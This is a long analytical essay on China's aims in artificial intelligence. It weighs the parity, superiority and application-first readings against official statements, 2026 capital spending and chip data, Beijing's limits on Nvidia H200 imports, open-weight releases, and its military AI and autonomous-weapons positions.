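In the summer of 2026, *International Security*, which had published the study, printed four letters about it, along with a reply from its authors (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026, *Correspondence*). Rush Doshi, whose book argues that China wants to displace the United States, wrote one of the letters, and Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall wrote another together. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou wrote one each.

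#### Which phrases and which sources

In a letter, Doshi objects to how Kang and his co-authors selected their evidence. Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, explains the objection in *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations. The selection makes it easy to mistake a failure to find evidence of an ambition for evidence that China doesn't have it. A search for three phrases would miss an ambition that officials express in other words.

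One candidate is "advancing towards the center of the world stage", a phrase that appeared in a *People's Daily* editorial in 2011. Officials expect China to complete this advance by 2049. The Center for Strategic Translation, which explains Party terms for English readers, calls the phrase one of the few statements of what a fully restored China would mean for other countries. It adds that most of the leadership's aspirations for 2049 are domestic, which supports Kang's view. The phrase is also vague, since more than one country can be near the center of a stage.

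Ghiselli and Hall object to relying on term counts because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, which a search for the country's name will miss. The November 2026 *Qiushi* article on AI governance, for example, blamed "a few countries" for export controls. The researchers chose speeches that name the United States, so their sample probably includes many from summits and state visits, where any leader would talk about cooperation.

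The word "hegemon" raises a similar problem, because it is an insult in Chinese political language. Huang contrasts the "hegemonic way" (霸道), or rule by force, with the "kingly way" (王道), or rule by virtue. An official who wanted China to be the most powerful country in the world would never say that it sought hegemony, because he would think of its leadership as rule by virtue. The absence of such a statement from 290 speeches is therefore very weak evidence that China does not want to be the most powerful country.

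Other official sources also make China seem less cooperative. Macikenaite cites Dai and Luqiu, who found that the tone of Chinese diplomacy became more combative after 2012, and Fisher and colleagues, who found that Chinese newspapers were more negative than the foreign ministry. The emphasis on cooperation therefore seems to result partly from which texts the researchers chose, though an angry tone isn't evidence of a plan to replace the United States.

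Kang and colleagues have a reasonable defence of their choices. Because some sources have more authority than others, they chose publications that carry the Party leadership's views. It was also fair to check how officials use the phrase about East and West, since American critics often cite it as proof of ambition. They read the texts closely as well as counting phrases, and report that leaders don't propose replacing the United States, whatever the audience. This is a good answer to people who rely on those phrases, but it is less effective against Doshi's work, which draws on a much wider range of Party texts.

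The phrase about East and West could be a cause for concern even if it is a description. If Doshi's theory is right, the belief that the West is declining leads to a more ambitious policy, and a leader who says the West is declining is expressing that belief.

#### Whether public words can show intent

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, welcomes the challenge to the consensus but thinks its data show only what China says it wants. He quotes the original article's admission that it is "impossible to know" whether the stated goals are empty. The article answers that the government teaches these goals in primary school, so it at least wants its own people to believe them. Gruffydd-Jones replies that this is still not the same as what the leaders themselves believe.

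He is right, but what a government teaches its people could still affect what it does. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a commentary on the study, argues that a message repeated to 1.4 billion people constrains the government, because contradicting it later would be politically damaging. It also accuses many analysts of treating hostile statements as sincere and peaceful ones as lies, with no principle for deciding which are sincere. Pillsbury does this openly when he trusts the hawks.

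The constraint may be weak, because the Party controls the schools and newspapers and can explain a change of policy in familiar language. It could present a lead in AI as a contribution to humanity without retracting anything it has said about hegemony. A reader of Pekingnology made a simpler objection, that rising empires have rarely announced that they wanted to dominate. Imperial Japan, for example, spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West. The reader suspected that China's official language would be much the same whether or not China had such ambitions.

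Intentions are no easier to infer from military and economic strength. Scobell and He (2026) argue in *The Washington Quarterly* that analysts who look only at capabilities get China "half right", because they assume that a state will want to do whatever it becomes able to do. Liu adds that a country can build weapons to use them, to deter others, or to prepare for a war it badly wants to avoid. He asks people who think China wants to dominate what evidence would change their minds. It is also fair to ask this of Kang and his co-authors, who would need to say what kind of official statement, short of an open claim to hegemony, would count as evidence against their view.

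#### Conduct that changes with power

Ghiselli and Hall also argue that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it now acts more often and accepts more risk than when it was weaker. They mention clashes with its neighbours, which they say the study seriously overlooks. A war over Taiwan would upend the regional status quo, no matter how old China's claim to the island is.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay says that Beijing often coerces its neighbours when it feels a direct threat to its core interests, but does not seek to invade or conquer them. *China’s ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, a January 2026 article by the same authors in Pearls and Irritations, repeats the point and describes Taiwan as a special case, not the first on a list of targets. It also suggests that China might compromise over managing the South China Sea, though China won't give up its claims there.

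Much of this disagreement is about what "limited" means. *The Defensive Aggressor*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that China's goals have barely changed since 1949 but its strategy for protecting them has. Kang and Ghiselli could both accept that, though Kang would stress that the list of demands hasn't grown, and Ghiselli that China enforces it harder. The enforcement would matter most to a neighbour with a disputed reef, while the list is more relevant to predicting whether China wants to replace the United States.

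### Why a country might seek parity for safety

None of this debate is directly about AI, but there is a separate argument that China has defensive reasons to want AI parity. The most concrete reason is its dependence on foreign chips. According to Huang, Chinese companies built their first AI products in the 2010s on Nvidia's chips and free American software such as Google's TensorFlow. By the early 2020s, Nvidia had more than 80 percent of the market for the most powerful chips. The United States therefore controlled something every Chinese AI company needed, and it later used that control by restricting exports.

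To escape this dependence, China needs large numbers of its own chips that are good enough, though not necessarily better than Nvidia's. Huang says Huawei's Ascend 910B performs about 90 percent as well as Nvidia's A100 when running trained models, and at a lower cost. The A100 came out in 2020, so the 910B is far from equal to the newest American chips, but it would keep many Chinese services running if imports stopped.

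China's memory of past weakness makes such dependence more painful. ChinaFile's *Where Is China's Foreign Policy Headed?* traces the leadership's concern with wealth, power and sovereignty to the country's division and humiliation by the West and Japan. Chinese leaders have expressed these goals since at least the May Fourth Movement, the 1919 protests against giving Japan Germany's former rights in Shandong. A government with this history would understandably object to needing a foreign licence for an essential technology.

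The same history can also support the view that China seeks superiority. China was humiliated after centuries at the centre of Asian politics, and its leaders talk about restoring its greatness. Independence and equal standing would satisfy one version of that goal, but someone who has China's earlier position in mind might want more than equality.

The remaining defensive motive is fear of what the United States would do with a large lead. Huang thinks Washington wants to make AI a new kind of "colonial" tool. It could force other countries to follow its rules by controlling chips, models and the interfaces that other companies' software uses to access those models. "Colonial" is a polemical term, but the American AI plan does call for unchallenged dominance. Paul Triolo saw a similar fear behind the Politburo's AI session of April 2025.

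The strength of this motive depends on how AI develops. If progress is steady, a country six months behind will have today's best models in half a year, and the lag may matter little outside a war. If AI speeds up AI research, the lag could grow. For example, if the leader starts six months ahead and its models let it work twice as fast, after a year it will have made two years of ordinary progress while its rival has made one, and the gap will be 18 months. A Chinese official who expects this would urgently want parity in frontier models purely for self-defence, but one who shares Di's doubts about superintelligence could wait.

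### Security without a fixed border

The Kang study is relevant to AI mainly through the motives it describes. A government that cares about stability at home, sovereignty and economic growth would want AI for its own ministries and factories, and a supply that foreigners can't cut off. The Perry World House commentary similarly interprets the Five-Year Plan's technology goals as an expression of long-standing security concerns. Macikenaite also cites Lim and colleagues, who analysed 9,016 of Xi's speeches, reports and statements and found that he paid more attention to domestic innovation and poverty relief in his second term.

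The finding that Chinese leaders rarely express a wish to lead the world doesn't extend to AI, where they have expressed it in both the 2017 plan and the 2026 Five-Year Plan. Defenders of the equal-standing reading have to explain those passages. They can say that leading in a technology is different from dominating other countries, or that the targets were meant to motivate officials. Both explanations are plausible, but the study of 12,000 articles doesn't test either.

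*Understanding the Challenge of China’s Rise*, a review of Chinese and English research, recommends defining intentions separately from aspirations, motives and goals. China's leaders may hope to have the world's best AI without intending to do whatever it would take to stay ahead. In that case, the published targets would be sincere, and the view that China seeks equal standing would still describe its policy.

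The comparison with borders is the hardest to apply because competition in AI has no comparable endpoint. China and Vietnam could settle their land border because both knew they had finished once they had drawn a line and signed the treaties. If security in AI means not being behind, even a wholly defensive Chinese government would have to keep racing for as long as the United States did.

Uncertainty about the size of the gap makes this worse. Suppose officials in Beijing can measure it only to within three months. To be sure of not being behind, they would have to be three months ahead by their own estimate. If American officials reasoned the same way, each government would seek a lead as a safety margin, and they couldn't both have one. An outsider who saw China trying to get ahead might conclude that it wanted superiority.

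In a related argument about military policy, Liu says that if other countries assume China wants to dominate, they will act to contain it. China may then build more weapons, which would seem to confirm the assumption. Chip controls could have the same effect, since they give Beijing a defensive reason to build a large chip industry, whose chips could also be used to train frontier models and improve weapons.

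### What China would do at rough parity

If China seeks equal standing, its effort after catching up should depend on what the United States does. China would spend more to stay level when American companies sped up, and it could slow down when they slowed down. If it wanted superiority, it would try to use an American slowdown to pull ahead.

China would also have good reason to accept a binding agreement that kept the two countries level, as long as it could check American compliance. Such an agreement would remove the danger of an American breakthrough without China having to pay to match every American advance. Beijing would probably insist on an equal role in drafting the rules, and would prefer to work through the United Nations, where it already has a veto in the Security Council.

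A China that sought security and equal standing would probably keep its own chip industry even if Washington lifted every export control, because it would remember the earlier controls and a later president could restore them. Continued spending on chips after parity would therefore be weak evidence against the equal-standing reading. It would be much stronger evidence if China kept expanding the computing power reserved for its largest models after American companies had stopped expanding theirs.

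Huang's version leads to a different prediction because he doesn't call for parity in every area. He wants China to concentrate its resources on its existing strengths, such as manufacturing and the commercial use of AI. China could then be clearly ahead in factory robots and cheap AI services while remaining behind in the most capable models. Huang would regard that as not losing, though American robot makers might regard it as a Chinese win.

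Equal standing would not necessarily bring peace. Taiwan is among the core interests that China has claimed throughout its rise, so even a government that did not want to lead the world could use its new strength there. Parity could therefore make a war over Taiwan more likely, as Work fears, even if China's aims had not changed. Kang and his co-authors think China is unlikely to settle Taiwan's status by force. They expect it to keep to the status quo unless Taiwan moves towards formal independence, and they advise Washington to oppose such a move openly.

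## The view that China puts the use of AI first, and what its spending shows

Much of what Chinese officials say at home, including the AI+ targets, fits the view that Beijing puts the use of AI ahead of matching the best American models. Spending is harder to interpret, because Chinese companies spend much less on AI than American ones, but the United States limits what they can buy, and their spending jumped in 2026.

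### Efficiency, adoption and machines

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that American companies are betting on AGI while most Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

Efficiency means getting more out of each chip. Chinese laboratories favour "mixture of experts" designs, which divide a model into many parts and run only a few of them for each word. *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission (Luong 2026), gives the example of an Alibaba model that has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time. Chinese laboratories also store a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. Chan (2026), in testimony to a House committee, says that this can halve the memory without making the model worse, but he also mentions research that found a loss of quality when the rounding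 is very coarse.

Some of this efficiency depends on American work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported that outsiders collected large numbers of answers from their models to train cheaper ones, a method called distillation, and Anthropic named three Chinese laboratories. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese researchers also publish real innovations. But distillation does make it cheaper to follow the leading laboratories than to lead, which would suit a government that could accept a short lag.

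Chan's main evidence on adoption is that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Low prices help adoption. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to Luong, and scored the same on one widely used index.

The physical machines include cars, smart glasses, delivery drones and a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate other apps. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan accepts that the American companies Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving technology, but he thinks China can build machines more cheaply because it already makes the batteries and sensors.

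Luong adds a reason why wide use might eventually produce better AI. A robot that handles car parts all day generates data that can't be found on the internet. Its maker can use the data to train better robots, sell more of them and collect more data. If this works, putting use first could give China a lead in robotics without a lead in language models. It is less clear how far data from one factory helps in another.

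In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the story of a race between the two countries to AGI powerful but misleading. He argues that American companies are in such a race, while China's strategy serves long-term development. His claim is about the Chinese state, so it can be true even though several Chinese founders plainly want AGI.

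At a Washington event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead hadn't already caused more trouble. He said that if he were Xi and listened to what the frontier laboratories were saying, he would find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart (2025), in *China’s AI Strategy: Adoption Over AGI*, answers that Chinese policymakers are much more concerned with getting AI into wide use soon. That is reasonable, but another possibility is that Beijing found the lead intolerable and couldn't do much about it.

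### What the contrast leaves out

CSIS accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions, but argues that this contrast hides harder questions. It isn't clear that China is better at spreading AI, that its industrial policy helps, or that its companies can raise enough money.

A single survey of AI use can be used to argue that either country leads. Microsoft found that Americans were more likely to use AI, but its estimates imply about 150 million working-age users in China and 58 million in the United States. Chinese firms make relatively little use of cloud computing, which makes it harder to upgrade thousands of them at once. Airbnb runs its customer service on an Alibaba model, which a survey would count as American adoption.

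China's industrial policy usually subsidises a whole sector, so many firms enter and cut prices. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. Cheap products spread quickly, but their makers have less to invest. Support is also unpredictable. It lasts one year in about a third of industries and more than a decade in a quarter. CSIS says this makes investors value subsidised companies less. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone.

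This evidence doesn't refute Chan or Ó hÉigeartaigh on what Beijing wants, because a government can put the use of AI first and still be bad at promoting it. Adoption figures are therefore poor evidence of priorities. China could have high adoption because its companies compete fiercely, or low adoption despite years of official effort.

### The ChinaTalk debate of early 2025

In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the Believer and the Skeptic mostly accepted the same spending figures but disagreed about how to interpret them.

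The Believer pointed to three commitments. Alibaba had promised more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had invested in the previous ten years. The Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for AI companies. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund, known as the "Big Fund", was worth $47 billion.

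The Skeptic converted the multi-year spending pledges to annual figures. Alibaba's pledge came to $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. The Bank of China's programme came to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American data-centre project. The bank's programme also covered robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and cautious state bankers would choose the projects. The Big Fund could have ordinary economic or military purposes. An earlier state "megaproject" in AI had spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

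They also argued about clusters, the groups of connected chips that companies use to train large models. The Skeptic said that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, while American companies were. The Believer blamed export controls and said that Chinese companies would build such clusters if they had enough chips. The Skeptic replied that the real shortage was of people who believed in AGI. China, the Skeptic said, had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of that size, but had scattered them over many small sites and left many underused.

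ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic but warned that the situation could change if the state or major investors began to concentrate resources. Companies have since greatly increased their spending.

### Capital spending in 2026

Most spending on AI infrastructure is capital spending, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the 2026 total for five American companies at up to $828 billion. Chinese figures are less complete because, although Alibaba and Tencent publish quarterly results, TikTok's owner ByteDance is private. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 total, and other reports that it might spend $100 billion in 2027.

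| Company | Capital spending | Period and status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2026, forecast |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion | 2026, forecast |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 2026, forecast |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 2026, forecast |
| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $88 billion | 2026, forecast |
| ByteDance | up to $70 billion | 2026, under discussion in September |
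| Tencent | 65.1 billion yuan ($9.7 billion) | July to September 2026 |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | July to September 2026 |

Alibaba is now spending faster than it promised in the pledge cited in ChinaTalk's debate. The pledge of 380 billion yuan came to about 127 billion a year, but 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reports that Alibaba spent more than 118 billion in the six months to September 2026. The American figures in the debate are also out of date. Amazon's forecast for 2026 is nearly three times what it spent in 2024, and Google's is nearly four times. The gap in dollars has therefore grown even though Chinese spending has risen fast.

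*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts actual spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta between July and September at more than $210 billion. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $17 billion in the same three months, so the American four spent roughly 12 times as much. Including ByteDance narrows the gap. If it spent the full $70 billion this year, and Alibaba and Tencent kept up their latest pace for a year, the three would spend about $139 billion, a little under a fifth of what the American four expect to spend.

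In March 2026 Luong cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China's major cloud companies had spent less than $40 billion in 2025 and would spend about the same in 2026. Alibaba and Tencent alone are now spending well above that rate. But the estimate left out ByteDance, so comparing it with the $139 billion would exaggerate the growth.

Higher spending also doesn't mean proportionally more computing power. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) lists Alibaba's reasons for the 60 percent year-on-year rise in its quarterly spending. They include more expensive chip components and the timing of purchases, as well as added computing capacity.

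### Chips and clusters

Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, and about half of those came from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the market. In 2026, Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips, and its Chinese competitor Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 chips.

Counting chips overstates China's strength. Feith's estimate to the Senate implies that each of those 750,000 chips would equal only about a twelfth to a fifth of an Nvidia B300, even if Huawei made no other chips in 2026. Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into a single system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

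Factories are the main bottleneck. China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, so its chipmakers use older machines and repeat some steps several times, which raises costs and ruins more chips. They aim to increase production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts many chips.)

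American data centres now hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Spending totals don't show how Chinese companies group their chips into clusters, so training runs are a better guide. In Luong's comparison of two 2025 models, the American company xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, 33 times the roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. The Skeptic's point about small clusters has probably held up better than the spending figures.

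Alibaba is still developing large models, though. Chinese companies used to train models on foreign chips and use domestic ones only to run the finished model. 王 (2026) reports in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* that Alibaba is now training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Alibaba also has a long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, far more than it would need if it only wanted to put chatbots into shopping apps.

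### What the state pays for

Most of the state money that outsiders can identify supports the supply of chips or the use of AI. The Big Fund pays for semiconductors. A new $138 billion national venture capital fund makes robots and other AI-driven machines a key target. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, according to Luong, and Beijing subsidises customers who use existing models.

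There are exceptions to the focus on using AI. The state has funded AGI research at BIGAI and now owns part of DeepSeek. The head of the Bank of China also named computing centres in eight official AI hubs as a priority for the bank's programme, and companies could use these centres for training. But the programme's $28 billion a year covers a range of industries, and ByteDance alone may spend two and a half times as much in 2026.

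The companies raise much of their money commercially. ByteDance sought a $20 billion loan in 2026, and banks offered $29.6 billion. 丁 says Citigroup and JPMorgan were coordinating the loan. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August. A year earlier it was spending 35 billion yuan a quarter on a food-delivery price war, but it has since shifted its attention to AI. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects investments in computing to pay for themselves within three years. Alibaba could make these investments without any view on whether China should overtake the United States.

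Chinese founders disagree about AGI as much as American ones do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot both want to build it, and Yang has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Robin Li of Baidu thinks today's best systems are far from it. Companies are making these choices, and Moonshot's money came partly from Alibaba, so the choices are weak evidence of the Politburo's views unless one accepts Johnson's argument that use and frontier research are parts of a single state policy.

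The state has more influence over whose chips the companies buy. In *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, Feng (2026) reports that ByteDance was giving a larger share of its budget to domestic chips, partly to reduce its political risk and partly to heed Beijing's call. ByteDance might have made some of that change anyway, since a company that has once lost access to foreign chips has reason to find other suppliers.

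### Constraint or preference

Export controls make Chinese spending hard to interpret. A company that buys few advanced chips may not want more, or may be unable to get them. Luong calls this an open question for China's whole approach to AI. Chan gives both explanations, saying that limited chips and capital pushed companies towards efficiency and that official policy pushed them towards adoption and machines.

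Prices suggest that companies want many more chips than they can get. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Buyers content with less computing wouldn't have pushed the price up that much. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that American rules still allow, with a list price of over $35 billion.

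In mid-November BIS (2026), the office that runs US export controls, tightened its rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, explains that data centres abroad must now identify the users behind their Chinese customers, and that chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries face extra licensing. Days later Wu told investors that changing rules on computing might force Alibaba to lower its long-term targets and total investment. He also cut his forecast for next year's growth in Alibaba's cloud revenue from 50 percent to between 30 and 45 percent. If Alibaba does spend less in 2028, its figures will look like a loss of interest in large-scale computing, though Wu, its chief executive, attributed a possible cut to the changing rules.

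Chinese companies are also smaller, so comparing total spending can mislead. Microsoft's forecast of $170 billion for 2026 averages $42.5 billion a quarter, while Alibaba spent $7.5 billion in its latest quarter. In absolute terms, Microsoft spends between five and six times as much.

Relative to the cash its operations generate, Alibaba is spending more than three times as much as Microsoft. Microsoft's operations brought in almost $183 billion in its latest financial year, and it is spending about 93 cents of each dollar. Alibaba had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan after capital spending of 50.5 billion, which implies that its operations brought in roughly 16 billion. It spent more than three yuan for every yuan that came in.

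That comparison is rough because it sets one quarter at Alibaba against a year at Microsoft, and Alibaba's other businesses also affect its cash. Microsoft was also under the least financial strain of the big American spenders. The other four in the table spent more than their operations brought in between July and September. The result is less extreme for ByteDance, which made a profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. If it earns the same in the second half and spends the full $70 billion, its capital spending will be 1.75 times its profit, compared with about 1.3 times for Microsoft.

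The largest Chinese companies are therefore spending heavily relative to what they can afford, which weakens the argument that low spending shows a lack of interest in advanced AI. Their spending doesn't show that they are racing to AGI either, because Alibaba's data centres also serve banks, carmakers and the users of its chatbot. Zheng (2026) notes in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that chip shortages limit how fast Chinese companies can expand services for their customers, so a country that put use first would also want many chips.

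### Turning away Nvidia's chips

China's policy is easier to interpret where the United States left it a choice. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is older than Nvidia's best chip but better for training AI than any chip made in China. By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government then restricted the imports.

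In July, China prepared to allow limited purchases of H200s. The aim, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy some H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for running their models, and total approvals might stay below 200,000. The first deliveries came in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

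By early November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters report, and several large internet companies had received only around 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported later in November that the company was no longer shipping them.

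The chips in Hong Kong would have been enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips each. ChinaTalk's Believer had said that China would build clusters of that size if it had the chips. The companies may well have wanted to build them, but the government kept most of the chips out.

All three readings can explain this decision. A government that put applications first would be willing to slow the training of the largest models to secure chips for everyday use. One that wanted equal standing would refuse to depend again on a supplier that Washington could cut off. A patient government that wanted superiority would accept a delay now to build its own chip industry and pull ahead later.

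The decision does count against a more urgent version of the superiority reading. If Beijing expected AGI within two or three years and thought the winner would gain a lasting advantage, it would have given up a great deal by leaving 600,000 useful chips in warehouses. The same is true if its aims were defensive and it feared an American breakthrough soon. Beijing might have been bargaining with Washington or expecting its companies to use the chips in other countries, but neither explanation suggests that it was in much of a hurry.

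Beijing made an exception to let companies buy foreign chips for training, which fits the application-first reading less well. If it cared only about use, it could have let them buy the chips to serve their customers instead. The exception suggests that officials also want Chinese companies to stay near the frontier, as long as they don't become dependent on Nvidia to do it.

### Giving models away

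Most of China's leading companies publish their models' weights. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi encouraged open-source development, and Luong describes openness as a choice China has made. But the companies also have commercial reasons. According to Luong, Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. A little-known company can also win users abroad by giving its model away, and those users can run the model on their own machines if the company lacks the chips to serve them all. American companies, which can sell access to better closed models, earn much more directly from them.

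The application-first reading predicts that the state would encourage open release, because a factory or hospital could then adapt a good model cheaply. The equal-standing reading predicts the same, because open models make it harder for any country to hold a monopoly. The superiority reading does too, at least while China is behind, because free models take business from American companies, as Di argued. Rogier Creemers, whom Zheng interviewed, thinks China hopes to create overseas markets by releasing models openly.

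The readings differ more about what China would do with a model that was clearly the best in the world. A government seeking superiority would have reason to keep it closed, because publishing the weights would give the lead to American companies within days. Chinese companies haven't had to make that choice, so their current openness is weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a lead. It does suggest that officials don't yet regard these models as decisive weapons, since they let Moonshot and Z.ai post them online, where the Pentagon can download them.

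### Licences for chatbots

China also requires companies to get a licence before offering a chatbot to the public. Baidu showed a demo version of its ERNIE bot in March 2023, then waited months for the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, to finish its rules and grant permission. Approval later took several months for some other companies. ChinaTalk's Skeptic took this as a sign that the government would slow AI down to preserve control and social stability. The Believer answered that a government can be cautious and still believe in AGI, since people who expect very powerful AI have more reason to fear it.

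A rule like this fits most easily with the equal-standing reading, in which the leadership worries above all about stability at home. It is also compatible with the superiority reading, which predicts speed where possible. A Party that wants to lead the world in AI still has to stay in power, and the licence applied to public release, so Baidu could keep training its next model while it waited.

If China puts the use of AI first, the rule is slightly surprising, because it delayed that use. Supporters of this view can say that officials care more about AI in industry than about public chatbots, or that they expect people to trust AI more once a regulator has checked it. The simpler explanation is that officials put political control ahead of the spread of AI when the two conflict.

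## Military AI: declared restraint and the army's preparations

Chinese officials also promise caution about AI in war. Since 2021 they have told other governments that major powers should not seek absolute military advantage through AI, and that humans must stay in control of weapons. Over the same period the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Communist Party's armed forces, has asked suppliers for drone swarms, ship-tracking software and tools for choosing targets. China's promises are narrow enough that the PLA could keep most of them and still buy nearly everything it has requested.

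### No absolute advantage

China made its first proposal on military AI in December 2021, at a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, said it was also the first such proposal under the treaty, according to Xinhua (2021). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called on countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and to avoid damaging the global strategic balance.

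The ministry did not define "absolute", but an absolute advantage presumably means a lead so large that the other side has no real defence. On that reading, a navy whose software spots submarines slightly sooner than its rival's does not have one, because the rival can still fight back. The wording would therefore allow parity or a moderate Chinese lead. The sentence is also a recommendation to everyone, which is weaker than a pledge by China.

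The ministry accepted that countries would keep developing "advanced weapon systems" for legitimate defence. It said they must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and it opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territory. Because Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, it would not see an AI-assisted attack on the island as a violation of this rule, though it would probably see American help for Taiwan as one.

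China also asked other countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology and to stop defining national security too broadly. Accepting the whole proposal would therefore mean agreeing to loosen the kind of export controls that slow China down.

Four years later, Beijing committed itself to part of this. China's State Council Information Office said in its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race with other ...". It accused "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority".

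In the same sentence that declares restraint on the arms race, the government also says that China "advances its military intelligence" in line with worldwide military trends and its own defence needs. "Military intelligence" here almost certainly means building AI into the armed forces, not spying. The government has therefore said publicly that China is preparing to use AI in war.

In the white paper, China calls for a legally binding treaty on space weapons, a draft of which it submitted with Russia in 2008 and updated in 2014. For military AI, it asks only for a "governance framework based on broad consensus", with no draft treaty, numerical limits or inspections. Part of the reason may be technical, since satellites are easier to count than software, which its owner can change overnight. But a government that wanted an agreement to preserve its parity with the United States could have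 proposed something more definite. China may not have done so because it did not think it had reached parity.

### The weapons China would ban

The same UN treaty is the setting for long-running talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It explained which weapons it had in mind in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). An "unacceptable" weapon has five features:

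1. It carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

The natural reading of the list is that a weapon must have all five features to qualify, and hardly any real weapon would. A drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own but returns when its operator recalls it lacks the third feature, so China could buy thousands of them under this reading. No sensible general would order a weapon that nobody can stop and that might kill his own soldiers, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

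China calls other autonomous weapons acceptable, even highly autonomous ones, provided that humans can suspend them at any time and that they comply with the laws of war. This position is coherent and would rule out a few reckless designs, but it is the position of a country that expects to use autonomous weapons. A treaty on these terms would restrict China very little, so China's support for one is weak evidence of its aims.

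### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Reuters reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), published by AsiaOne.

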